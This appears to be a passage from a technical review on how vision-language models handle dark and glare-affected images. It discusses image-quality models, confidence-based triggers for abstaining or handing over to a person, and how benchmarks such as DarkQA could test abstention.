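For colour constancy, a model needs to keep information about the light so that it can estimate the light and correct for it. This is harder when a narrow spotlight hits only a ball and not the table around it, because the model can no longer use the table to estimate the light.

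Some questions are about the lighting itself. A driving model must detect whether brake lights are on and which traffic signal is lit, and a captioning model should be able to identify a night scene. A model that ignored brightness entirely could not detect when an image was too dark to interpret reliably.

### Knowing when not to answer

When an image is too poor, it may be safest for the vision-language model to abstain and defer to a person or another sensor. This requires a way to detect when an answer is likely to be wrong. One candidate is a model that judges image quality, like the one Tian and colleagues trained for NightIQA.

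Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B first on 6,769 pictures with simulated noise, blur and bad exposure, then on 953 real night photographs. For each question about the night photographs, the model wrote several answers, and the training favoured those that were correct, resembled people's explanations and followed the required format. Accuracy on 1,078 questions about other photographs rose from 63.8% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the type and severity of the fault rose from 59.3% to 78.2%.

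Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times larger than the trained model, scored 80.2% without this training, with only five fewer correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the real photographs, which raised accuracy to 77.2% without the simulated ones. The trained model's final score may be slightly too high, because Tian and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the best of five stages of training.

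Their tests measure how well the model describes a picture's faults, not how well it would work as a trigger. A trigger has to take the question into account, because a dark photograph may be clear enough to show that a street is empty but not to read a number plate. The trained model could help with this, since it correctly answered 81.7% of the questions about where a fault was. A system might then abstain only when the fault covers the part of the picture needed to answer the question.

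The model's own confidence is another candidate, and it does depend on the question. Suppose a trigger hands over a share $d$ of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the right ones. If the original accuracy is $a$, the accuracy of the answers that remain is

$$A_{\text{kept}} = \frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-d)}$$

Mammen and colleagues found that, under glare, Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 29.5% on NuScenes-QA-mini and its confidence score had an AUROC of 60%. With that AUROC, a trigger based on the score could, for instance, hand over 59% of the wrong answers but also 45% of the right ones. The system would then hand over 55% of all questions, and only 36% of the answers it kept would be correct. For LLaVA-OneVision, with an AUROC of 52%, the trigger would be little better than chance.

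Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence hardly changed as glare lowered its accuracy, so a confidence correction that worked on clear images would still leave it overconfident under glare. A developer would need to calibrate the confidence on images with glare too, or give the correction a separate measure of image quality.

DepthVision switches to another sensor based on the image's average brightness. This rule is crude but fast, and it improved overall night accuracy for both VLMs tested. But the rule only selects which picture to use, so the VLM still answers every question, even when neither picture shows the information needed to answer it.

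Handing over to a person works only if that person has better information or enough time. An operator looking at the same dark video may have no better information than the model, and a driver who gets a late warning does not have enough time to respond.

DarkQA could test abstention directly if its answer lists included a "can't tell" option and people marked which questions they could still answer at each darkness level. Testers could then report how often a model abstains, how accurate its other answers are, and how often it abstains when the answer is still visible.
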